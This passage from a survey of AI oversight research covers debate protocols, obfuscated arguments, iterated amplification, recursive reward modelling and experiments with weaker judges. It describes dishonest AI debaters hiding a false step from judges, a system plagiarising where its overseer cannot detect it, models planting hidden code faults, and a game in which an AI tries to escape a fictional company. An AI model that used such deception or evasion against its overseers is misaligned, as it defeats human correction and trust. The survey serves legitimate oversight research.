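The result needs debaters with unlimited computing power, so that Alice can fill in every gate and Bob can see at once which one is wrong. Everyone must also agree on the circuit that expresses the question. Alice must not be able to change her working after Bob points to a gate, and the judge must check that gate without error, which is easy when it is an "and". Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a judge would have to read if the debaters had limited computing power or the question depended on human values.

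For most questions that people bring to AI systems, nobody can write out the required judgement as a network of logic gates. For example, a person has to judge whether a paragraph in a lease threatens a bakery. Theorists therefore treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question without revealing how it got there. Its answers are correct by definition. A task then becomes a procedure that consults the oracle at certain points, and a good debate needs to consult it only rarely.

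Real debaters have limited computing power, but in the original proof an honest debater may need to do an impossible amount of work to beat a liar. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their version, the honest debater needs only polynomial time to beat an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge consults the human only a few times. They call the debate "doubly efficient" because it is efficient for both the honest debater and the judge.

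The debaters, however, have to write out every step of the argument in a form that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI system that submits a large software change. It would have to document how and why every part of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An honest opponent could then find a flaw by going through the steps one at a time.

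For many tasks this would take far too much writing. Suppose an argument splits into ten claims, each of those splits into ten more, and this continues for six levels. The bottom level then has a million claims. An ordinary debate follows a single path down and mentions only 60 claims, so researchers would like to keep this shortcut, known as recursive debate. To use it, though, somebody has to know which path leads to the error.

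### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose Alice offers an argument with 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob can only guess, so he finds the false step once in 1,000 debates, and Alice is rewarded for winning the other 999. If the false step rests on 1,000 smaller steps, only one of them false, Bob has to guess right twice, and he succeeds once in a million debates.

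Alice can make an obfuscated argument of this sort without knowing more than Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an example about prime numbers that goes back to Beth Barnes. Both debaters receive the product of two huge primes. They can quickly test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Much of the encryption on the internet has relied on this difficulty. Alice nevertheless claims that the number is prime. She divides the range in which the smaller factor must lie into 1,000 intervals and claims of each that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false, but neither can identify it without finding the factors.

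In this example a judge could run the quick test herself. On most questions she has no such test, only Bob's claim that there is a flaw somewhere in Alice's argument. She can't side with him whenever he claims this, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. But if she sides with Alice unless Bob finds the flaw, Alice can win with any false answer if she hides the flaw well enough that Bob can't find it.

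Barnes and Paul Christiano came across the problem at OpenAI, where they had people debate tricky physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. Some dishonest debaters got away with making vague claims and changing their meaning when challenged. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe a rule against this, which they also called cross-examination. A debater may question an earlier copy of the opponent, which cannot adjust its answer to fit the later argument because it hasn't seen it.

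This made evasion harder, but dishonest debaters could still win with a long chain of plausible steps. The honest debater might have reached the right answer by another route, and so know that the conclusion was false, but still be unable to say which step had failed. Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that obfuscation arose naturally in these experiments, which suggests to them that debaters may well end up obfuscating in some settings. These were small, exploratory experiments with people, so they give little idea of how often trained AI systems would obfuscate.

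The central claim of the 2018 proposal was that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That claim is false in the prime-number example, even though the judge makes no mistake and the debaters are equally capable. Training the judge would not help, because Bob is the one who lacks the necessary skill.

### Prover-estimator debate

In an ordinary debate, Bob has to find Alice's mistake. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, asks him only how likely each of her claims is to be true. Alice then has to find the mistake in his probabilities. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, and a debate goes like this:

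1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the question into smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another. He might say, for example, that exactly one of them is false.
4. Trusted software draws a set of true and false answers at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the question. If this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If she got the direction wrong, she loses.
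5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process on that claim.
6. At the bottom, the judge answers the final sub-question, and the players settle up according to how far Bob's probability was from her answer.

In the prime-number debate, Bob first says that the number is almost certainly not prime. When Alice presents her 1,000 intervals, he says that exactly one of her claims is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This agrees with his earlier estimate, so Alice gains nothing by comparing the two. She must now pick a claim on which his estimate is wrong. Almost any interval she picks will contain no factor, but Bob already thought that 99.9 per cent likely, so his error is one part in a thousand and her reward is about as small. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the false claim, even though Bob still cannot tell which one it is.

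Bob can also lie, so the protocol has to protect an honest Alice too. Suppose she says, correctly, that most of the 99 studies of a drug are sound and show that it works (66 do). Bob gives her claim a 10 per cent probability. Alice lists the studies. If Bob then gives an honest probability for each, together they imply that she is almost certainly right, which contradicts his 10 per cent, and she wins. To stay consistent, he has to put a 90 per cent chance on at least 17 of the 66 failing, since she would otherwise still have a majority. He must therefore give at least one of them a more than 20 per cent chance of being unsound. Alice picks that study, the judge finds it sound, and Bob loses. The stakes rise each round, so he doesn't gain by delaying his loss.

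This protection works because the conclusion does not depend on any one study. Suppose instead that Alice has a correct proof with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary. A dishonest Bob can claim, as he did about the intervals, that one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Alice knows that every step is true, but whichever step she picks, Bob's stated probability that it is false is off by only one in a thousand. The rewards are almost the same as in the debate about the prime, so the judge can't use them to tell whether the proof is sound or obfuscated.

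Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success to an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. Suppose each of the smaller claims has at most a probability ε of being wrong, in whatever combination. The argument is ρ-stable if

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

for every ε. When two thirds of the studies favour the drug, ρ is about 4. For the proof with 1,000 necessary steps, ρ is 1,000, and the guarantee is worth very little. Alice needs only one stable way of arguing for her answer, and training should teach her to prefer it to unstable ones.

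If no stable argument exists, an honest Alice may lose even though both debaters know she is right. The judge then misses a correct answer, but this doesn't make her accept a false one, because the guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds for unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this limitation reasonable, since an argument that depends on the exact combination of many fuzzy human judgements deserves suspicion anyway. They suggest that debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean, where proofs don't need to be stable, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

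The guarantee is also limited to average rewards over many questions, so a judge can still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate. It assumes that an honest Alice can answer every smaller claim she raises. The bound on how much computing Bob needs contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims Alice makes at each level. This factor is 512 for three claims but about a billion for ten, so the theorem is practical only for arguments that split into a few parts at a time. The 1,000 intervals work as an illustration only because Bob can describe his uncertainty about them in a sentence.

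A more serious problem in practice is that the proof constructs Bob's strategy using the true answers, which nobody has during training. The proof shows that a strategy that takes fairly little compute exists, but experiments are needed to determine whether training would find it.

The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the revised paper of July 2026 lists them as co-authors.

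### Checking a sample

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen, gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of question. Alice again divides her claim into smaller ones, but now she says which of these are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick one of her claims at random and continue the debate there.

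In their example, an AI system has written a social science paper and must justify a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers meet this test. If most of the papers actually fail, at most 49 pass, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim, without knowing where the false claims are. If Alice had claimed that only 50 papers passed, a single error could have changed the result, and Bob would have had to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can object that such an argument is too sensitive to error, and Alice loses.

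When the argument has several levels, Bob needs to be lucky at each one. With ρ = 4 and three levels, he has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of reaching a false final sub-question. About 190 such debates would give a 95 per cent chance of catching the lie at least once. If each claim rested on 99 others, checking everything would require examining 970,299 final sub-questions.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, the new protocol gives guarantees that hold for each question, not just on average, and makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so developers would have to keep retraining him as she changes. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable with the new protocol.

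Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol for these arguments that treats human judgement as a black box needs a number of human judgements that grows at least in proportion to ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. Their protocol already achieves this, so better rules would gain little unless they made use of how human judgement works inside. Proofs about ordinary computer programs do something similar by using the program's code, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the equivalent code for human judgement.

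Bob now only has to measure how sensitive Alice's argument is, which is a standard calculation, and then draw a claim at random. He does not have to know whether any of her claims is true. Ordinary software could do this, so the judge may not need a second AI system.

### One system and no opponent

For ordinary computations, the judge doesn't need two debaters. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a single all-powerful system can convince a fast judge of the right answer to any question in PSPACE, provided that she can ask it random questions. If the system lies, she will almost certainly catch it. But the proof turns the whole computation into algebra, which requires access to the inside of every step, so it fails when some steps are human judgements. The 2018 debate result still holds in that case, which is one reason AI safety researchers preferred two systems to one.

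Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, returned to the single system because they doubt some of the assumptions behind debate. Debate needs two equally capable systems, at least one of them honest and both properly motivated to argue, and a developer may not be able to arrange this.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no protocol with only one system, and so no opponent, works for every computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on all of the box's answers being right, the judge in such a protocol must check every one. In a debate, an all-powerful Bob would tell her which answer was false.

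Chen and colleagues found two situations in which one system is enough. In one, the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. The system in effect commits itself to all the judgements it relied on, and the judge checks a random sample. If the result can tolerate errors in 5 per cent of the judgements, it can be false only if more than 5 per cent are wrong, and a sample of roughly 20 has a good chance of including one of the errors. The judge must also check that the system consulted the human about the right questions, and much of the mathematics is about doing this efficiently. Li and colleagues point out that this robustness is a special case of the low sensitivity their own protocol requires.

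In the other situation, a black box gives answers that follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so the judge can detect a false answer at almost any point and needs only one query. Human judgement doesn't have this structure, but databases can be converted into it. This protocol is secure only against a system with limited computing power, because it relies on cryptography that a system with unlimited computing power could break.

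A judge who checks randomly chosen parts of a system's argument is better placed than one in a consultancy, even though both hear from only one system. In a consultancy, the system can keep to the points that favor its case, but here it must defend whichever parts the judge picks. An opponent is still valuable when a single flaw could invalidate the argument and the opponent can find that flaw. If the opponent can't find it either, the judge still has to rely on sampling.

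Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. As with Goldman's agreeing experts, this helps only if people make unrelated mistakes. A misconception they all share will count as correct in the proof.

### What is left for the judge

Nearly all of these proofs require little intelligence from the judge, but they do require her to answer the final sub-question correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes what happens when she sometimes makes mistakes. In its model, a person questions a single AI system and checks its answers one at a time. She rejects the claim after one failed check and accepts it after enough successful checks.

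Suppose a check has a one in four chance of exposing a false claim when the judge carries it out properly, and she wants no more than a 5 per cent risk of accepting a false claim. If she does 99 per cent of her checks properly, she needs 11 passes in a row, and she will accept a true claim at least about 90 per cent of the time, assuming that the system always answers well. If she does only 90 per cent properly, she needs 12 passes, but the minimum for true claims falls to about 28 per cent, because a single mistake can make her reject one. She may do better than that, since not every mistake changes the outcome. Still, a judge who decides many small questions has to be very reliable on each, even if each is easy.

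Zhang and colleagues show that smaller checks can help because they are easier to do properly. They also cite experiments by Saunders and colleagues in 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and combining those verdicts gave unreliable results. Unlike a gate in a circuit, a sentence in a legal argument may change meaning when it is taken out of context.

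The judge also needs to see that the smaller claims settle the larger one. Li and colleagues assume that everyone has agreed on a rule for combining the smaller claims and that people can easily verify that the rule is good. The rule "most published papers support it" is easy to apply, but deciding that a majority of published papers is good evidence for a statistical assumption takes some knowledge of the field. In the debate over the bakery's lease, Alice might divide the question by asking whether each clause alone could ruin the tenant. The bakery's owner could judge every clause correctly and still be ruined by two clauses that are harmless separately. Bob can point this out, but the owner has to be able to follow his argument.

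The judge must also be willing to reject arguments that may be right. The protocols against obfuscation exclude delicate arguments, however convincing they sound. These rules account for the judge's limits, but they help only if she follows them even when a capable system presents a brilliant argument that depends on every one of its 50 steps.

None of these demands grows just because the debaters become more capable. A final sub-question that the judge can answer today will be no harder when a better system asks it. To this extent, the theory supports the view that a judge needs only a fixed level of ability. But the theorems apply only to questions that break down into parts she can judge, and they don't establish which real questions do. If better systems increasingly rely on ideas that can't be broken down in this way, she will have to refuse more of their correct answers or learn the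 ideas. The proofs also offer no protection against systematic human error, since they treat her answers to the final sub-questions as true.

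## Does recursive oversight need an overseer stronger than the system overseen?

Recursive oversight tries to make the judge more capable, whereas debate relies on the systems to simplify a dispute until she can judge it. In recursive oversight, the overseer is usually the judge with assistance, and she may then be stronger than the system she oversees even if she is much weaker alone.

### Iterated amplification, step by step

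Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned iterated amplification into a working training procedure and tried it on five small problems. One amounts to following a card through a machine that shuffles 64 cards the same way every time. The model gets a table of where one shuffle moves each card and must compute where a card ends up after as many as 63 shuffles.

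Suppose the question is where the card in position 7 will be after 40 shuffles. The person training the model doesn't know, but she does know that 40 shuffles are 20 shuffles followed by 20 more. A round of training goes like this:

1. She asks one copy of the current model where a card in position 7 goes after 20 shuffles. It answers 31.
2. She asks another copy where a card in position 31 goes after 20 shuffles. It answers 12.
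3. She puts the two together and gives 12 as the answer to the original question.
4. The developers train the model to answer 12 to that question directly, without splitting it.
5. After many such questions, the improved model supplies the copies for the next round.

At first the model answers at random and is no help. She can still work out two or three shuffles from the table by herself, and the model learns to copy those answers. With its help she can then work out four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on.

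A person would soon tire of splitting questions and combining answers, so a second model learns to predict how she does it. In these experiments, a short program did the splitting instead of a person. Training required between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to this program per problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The models learned all five problems almost as quickly as models that received the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question.

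Christiano and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether people can split up interesting real questions, though they expect that people can. If a person wanted to compare two designs for a transit system, for instance, copies of the model could estimate costs, delays and the needs of different passengers, and the person could then weigh these.

Amplification works only if a person and copies of the model together do better than one copy alone, since the model would otherwise have nothing to learn from them. Christiano and colleagues expect the team to be "modestly smarter" than the model at every point in training. Even a small lead, such as ten copies under the person's direction doing 10 per cent better than a single copy, is enough for another round of training.

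This design needs an overseer stronger than the system, but the judge only has to be stronger when assisted. The work she does herself is of the same kind in the last round as in the first. If every question leads to three smaller ones, there are 59,049 small questions ten levels down. The final model approximates what a team of that many copies of the judge could do.

A person who splits a task among copies of a model loses their advantage over a single copy if the model has an ability that nobody can reproduce by dividing up the work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and has an intuitive understanding of them far beyond any human's. A person who cut a protein into ten pieces and gave each piece to a different copy might well do worse than one copy that saw the whole protein. Training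 the model to imitate that person would then make it worse.

### Knowing what the system knows

An overseer who is stronger overall may lack the one fact she needs. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem and illustrated it with plagiarism. Suppose a system has to write an original story and copies one from an obscure novel. The system has information about where the story came from, but the overseer might have to search every book ever published to discover the copying, even if she is a far better critic than the system is a writer. If she rewards the story for its originality, she trains the system to copy.

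Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work, describes what the overseer would need. Her reward must estimate the work's real value, and the estimate must be efficient relative to the system, which means roughly that the system can't predict when she will overrate or underrate something. A system that seeks reward then does best by doing good work. The plagiarizing system can predict exactly where she will go wrong, even though she is smarter than it is.

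Christiano's standard for a good enough overseer is universality. *Towards formalizing universality* defines this, roughly, as being better informed than any simpler computation, including the system under oversight. The definition depends on whose beliefs we would trust. Let 𝔼₁ stand for the overseer's expectations, 𝔼₂ for the system's and 𝔼 for our own. The overseer's beliefs dominate the system's if

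𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[X] | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every reasonably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. For example, the overseer may expect a bridge to last 30 years while the system expects it to last five. If her beliefs dominate, we should still expect 30 on hearing this, because she has already taken account of whatever made the system say five.

An overseer stronger than the system would solve the informed oversight problem. If she gives each plan a reward equal to her estimate of its value, and the system picks one plan over another because its reward is higher, then she must think the chosen plan is better. Since we trust her beliefs over the system's and our own, we should think so too.

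Universality therefore requires an overseer stronger than the system, though ideally only slightly. Even this is hard in practice, because machine learning often finds programs that work without anyone knowing why. If a program recognises dogs reliably, the overseer can't disregard what it has learned about dogs just because she doesn't understand it. Christiano considered letting the overseer's helpers inspect the system's computations or train alongside it, but he thought none of his practical suggestions was plausibly universal without some further mechanism. He also left open whether some kinds of reasoning work but can't be understood even by large teams of people.

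### Help with evaluating

In the version of amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested, the assisted judge writes the answers that the model learns to imitate, so she must be better than the model at producing them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which she only has to evaluate the model's work.

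A human judge first trains a model on a task whose results she can evaluate unaided. That model then helps her evaluate a second model's work on a harder task, the second helps her with a third, and so on. For example, if a system writes fantasy novels, the judge would have to read each one to score it without help. Instead, helper models summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, so a helper can be less capable than the system that writes the novels.

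Recursive oversight relies on Leike's claim that work is usually easier to assess than to do. Leike and colleagues make an exception for yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as finding the answer. For these, they suggest asking for an explanation as well.

The judge also has to evaluate everything that matters. Helpers who check only plot, grammar, characters and prose won't notice that a story was copied from another book. According to Leike and colleagues, training may push any aspect of the work that the judge neglects in an arbitrary direction. They suggest that one model could list what to evaluate and another could look for omissions.

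As tasks get harder, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of the details to systems she has come to trust. Similarly, the plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses AI capabilities as well as human overseers to oversee sufficiently powerful systems.

### How large a gap can one step cross?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a weaker overseer succeeds. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results:

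chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((system's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400)).

If the overseer and the system have equal ratings, the overseer has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If the system is rated 400 points higher, the overseer's chance is about 9 per cent, or one game in 11.

The researchers had language models play four games in which one side misbehaves and the other tries to stop it. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company. In the fourth game, a debate, the overseer is the judge, who tries to pick the right side.

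Engels and colleagues gave every model two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They compared these with the model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, then level off once the model played perfectly. In their main debate test, more capable models were better judges, but stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the side hiding the fault more than the side looking for it.

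From these patterns they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general rating was 400 points higher than the first overseer's. The estimated success rates were 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 for Mafia, 10.0 for Backdoor Code and 9.4 for Wargames. They differ because a 400-point lead in general rating gives a bigger advantage in some games than in others, so the 91 per cent figure applies only when both players are rated on the same scale. Debate has by far the highest rate, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas a random player would almost never win the other games.

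These estimates use the number of steps that gives the highest chance of success. Rather than overseeing the strongest system directly, a trusted model can oversee a slightly more capable one, which oversees the next if that step succeeds. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' chances of success, trying each number of steps from one to 20.

Suppose the last system is 1,200 points above the first overseer, and general ability translates into skill at the game point for point. Suppose also that the game favours overseers, so that one has a 600-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. The formula then gives these results:

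| Number of steps | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |
| 7 | 92% | 57% |
| 12 | 95% | 52% |
| 20 | 96% | 42% |

Smaller steps are easier, but there are more of them that can fail. Seven is the best number here.

Without the 600-point advantage, splitting the gap doesn't help, because a single step of 400 points succeeds 9 per cent of the time, while two steps of 200 points both succeed only 6 per cent of the time. A chain of overseers, each weaker than the system it oversees, can therefore oversee a much stronger system than a single overseer could, but only where catching a fault is easier than hiding one from an equally capable overseer. This is the old question of whether checking work is easier than producing it, except that here the producer is trying to make the check fail.

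The exact numbers warrant little confidence because Chatbot Arena ratings partly measure what people like, the researchers told the models to misbehave rather than training them to, and they tested only single steps of oversight.

### Errors along the chain

A chain of reliable steps is less reliable than each step alone. If five steps each succeed 95 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all five succeed about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). For the whole chain to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99 per cent of the time. A chain of 14 steps at 95 per cent each will more likely than not have at least one failure.

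The card problem shows how errors can build up. The answer for 40 shuffles needs two correct answers for 20 shuffles, and each of those needs two for ten. If a model correctly answers 99 per cent of questions about two or three shuffles, and nothing corrects its mistakes, it will correctly answer only about 85 per cent of questions about 32 to 63 shuffles. Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly with each doubling, though their models still learned the problem.

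Shared errors can make the chain more likely to succeed. If all five overseers have the same blind spot, and it matters in 5 per cent of cases, they will all fail in the same cases. The chain will then succeed 95 per cent of the time, rather than the 77 per cent expected if their errors were independent. But no later overseer will notice an earlier one's mistake, and extra checkers with the same blind spot are as little use as Goldman's second expert who merely repeats the first.

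A flaw does more damage if it grows as one model passes it to the next. If the steps succeed 95, 90, 85, 80 and 75 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 44 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that connections between steps could make errors either accumulate or fade. Leike and colleagues called which of these happens an important open question in 2018. They hoped that groups of models, or models trained to look for one another's mistakes, could keep small errors from growing.

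### Is it easier to criticise a critique?

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether criticising a critique is easier than criticising an answer, and whether each further level is easier still. If so, a judge who can't assess a proof might be able to assess a criticism of it or, failing that, a criticism of the criticism.

In one study, 32 graduates worked on multiple-choice exam questions in five subjects, with 64 questions per subject. Some people answered a question directly. Others compared two of those answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. Still others did the same with two critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66 per cent for the first answers to 83 per cent for critiques, 91 per cent for critiques of critiques and 94 per cent for a third level of criticism. Participants also became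 more confident.

But a person at the second level can draw on four earlier pieces of work, so Wen and colleagues compared each level with a majority vote that took about the same total effort. Critiques of critiques beat a vote among ordinary answers in every subject, by up to 9 percentage points. Their lead over a vote among ordinary critiques was 0 to 4 points, or at most about three questions out of 64. So most of the gain came from having critiques at all, and there is only weak evidence that the next level is easier still.

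The researchers then had people judge the work of AI models that were better than them at the task. On harder mathematics questions, people working alone got 44 per cent right, and the larger of the two models, Qwen2.5-72B, got 63 per cent. People who compared two of the model's answers got 69 per cent, and people who also saw two of its critiques got 70. These assisted judges did better than either the people or the model alone, as amplification requires. A third level lowered accuracy to 66 per cent, and accuracy also fell with the smaller model in both mathematics and English.

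Wen and colleagues found notable weaknesses in AI models' higher-level criticism when the models did all the judging. The Qwen2.5 models are far behind the best systems of late 2026, so this result may be out of date. The human judges' limits are less likely to have changed.

### Experts who can only say no

Some questions draw on several fields, and nobody is expert in all of them. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be quite sure that it isn't the heart. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) worked out how to measure an AI system's accuracy from judgements that only rule answers out.

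Suppose each question has four possible answers and a specialist for each one. Somebody picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the answer in her field is the right one. If she says yes, the question is settled. If she says no, she has ruled out one of the three wrong answers, each with equal probability. A system that gives a wrong answer will therefore have chosen the excluded one a third of the time. If its answers match an excluded option on 6.7 per cent of these questions, it must be wrong on about 20 per cent of them. With K options, and q as the share of questions on which the system avoids the excluded option,

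accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

A "no" contains less information than a full answer, so the method needs more judgements. For a system that is right 80 per cent of the time on four-option questions, the method needs 3.5 times as many to reach the same precision. Yin and colleagues report that the method could evaluate language models without an answer key and guide the automatic design of better AI agents.

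Here the overseers can be weaker than the system on every question, because each only needs to be able to check one option. But they have to be very reliable. With four options, an error of one percentage point in q becomes three points in the estimated accuracy, and with ten options it becomes nine. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, with a specialist for each. It gives only an overall accuracy rate, so a patient whose diagnosis the cardiologist has not excluded still can't be sure that it is right.

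### Who vouches for the helper?

Recursive oversight seems to assume what it sets out to establish. If a bakery owner trusts a model's reading of her lease because an earlier model helped her check it, she needs a reason to trust the earlier model. If her reason is that another model approved of it, she has no better grounds than before. Engels and colleagues simply treat a system as trusted once a trusted overseer has overseen it successfully.

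The problem is most obvious when the model helping the overseer is also the model being overseen. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a form of amplification in which a person uses a model's help to check that same model whenever it changes. If the model has learned to hide something from her, her helper may have learned to hide it too.

Christiano found a related difficulty with universality. An AI system might manipulate people by showing them something long and complicated, so he considered letting each member of the overseeing team see only small, simple inputs. But these people would then know less than we do, so the team could not count as universal from our point of view. We would have to judge its universality from a more limited point of view and decide whether that was good enough. He admits that this risks begging the question, though he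 thinks it is probably all right.

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that trust starts outside the chain, with a person's own checks, so no model has to check itself. Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modelling to proof by induction, in which a mathematician proves a statement for the first number and then shows that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. The first helper does work that the person can check unaided, such as reading one paragraph of a lease. She then uses that helper to check the second, and the second to check the third.

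This removes the circularity, but Leike and colleagues' argument holds only if errors stay within bounds as they accumulate and reward modelling produces well-behaved systems in the first place. Unlike a step in a mathematical induction, a step in a chain of overseers is not certain to hold. A model that was honest and accurate about paragraphs the owner could read may be neither when it interprets a loan agreement that she can't.

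She can rely less on trust if she accepts only help she can check, such as a quotation from the lease. But she can't check a helper's report that it found nothing else wrong. This is a reason to combine recursive oversight with debate, where an opponent gains by finding an omission.

Developers can also measure a helper's reliability by giving it work with faults they already know about, as in the game Backdoor Code. In that game, more capable models were more likely to plant a working fault, but the working faults were no harder for overseers to detect. Engels and colleagues add that many of these faults would have been obvious to a person. Such a test measures how well an overseer catches faults that somebody already knew how to plant, and the overseer may do worse on faults that nobody has thought of.

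## What do experiments show when the debaters are more capable than the judge?

In debate experiments, researchers ask a judge questions that someone else can already answer, let more capable systems argue in front of her, and count how often she is right. The correct answers are known in advance, as they are when developers plant faults in a piece of work for an overseer to find.

### Sandwiching

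Researchers call the standard design sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues formalised it the following year. It needs non-experts, an AI system better at the task than they are, and experts better than the system. The non-experts do the task with the system's help but not the experts', and the experts then mark the result. For example, a group of bakery owners might question an AI system about a pile of leases, and property lawyers would mark their conclusions. If the owners did about as well as the lawyers, the method would have made up for the owners' lack of legal knowledge. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the non-experts should also finish with justified confidence that the work is right.

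In practice, researchers usually replace the experts with an answer key, and often replace the non-experts with a weaker AI model. Model judges are cheap enough that researchers can collect thousands of verdicts, but a weak model may make different mistakes than a person would.

Researchers need to compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with both her accuracy after a consultancy and her accuracy unaided. A consultant who argues for a wrong answer may leave her less accurate than she would be with no help, so debate can beat consultancy without improving on her unaided accuracy.

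### Lacking the text and lacking the ability

Many early experiments used questions about long passages of text. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that having people debate such questions for one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues hid the passage from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. Debate then worked well with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4 debaters. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who could not see the passage, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

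Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the judge's disadvantage in these later experiments was artificial. She did not have the text, and a genuine quotation could supply the part she needed. Quotations may not help a judge who has the whole text but cannot follow the reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues tested judges with each of these problems. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Their main debater was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were other models, weaker than the debater or equal to it. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judges could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judges saw everything the debaters saw.

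Debate beat consultancy on every task. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat a judge working alone, but not a judge who could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate gave a judge who was weaker than the debaters, but not too weak, at most a small advantage over working alone. This suggests that much of debate's early success came from giving judges information they lacked.

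Consultancy was also a weak baseline, because half the time the consultant was assigned the wrong answer and the judge heard only the case for it. Kenton and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the system chose which answer to defend. This is closer to training, where a system gives its own answers. A lone consultant convinced the judge about as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often and accepted right ones slightly less often.

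Across a range of tasks, stronger debaters made judges, including a weaker one, more accurate. If greater ability had helped liars more than it helped their opponents, accuracy should have fallen. This result favours the view that a judge can be far weaker than the system it judges.

### Five pairs of models

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal returned to tasks in which nothing is hidden from the judge. In their debates, one model writes an answer and a second copy of the same model says whether it agrees. Both then speak for two rounds, and a weaker model decides whether the answer is right. In the consultancy, the first model defends the same answer without a critic. Neither setup makes a model defend an answer it would reject, so this consultancy is a fairer comparison for debate than one in which the model is assigned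 a side.

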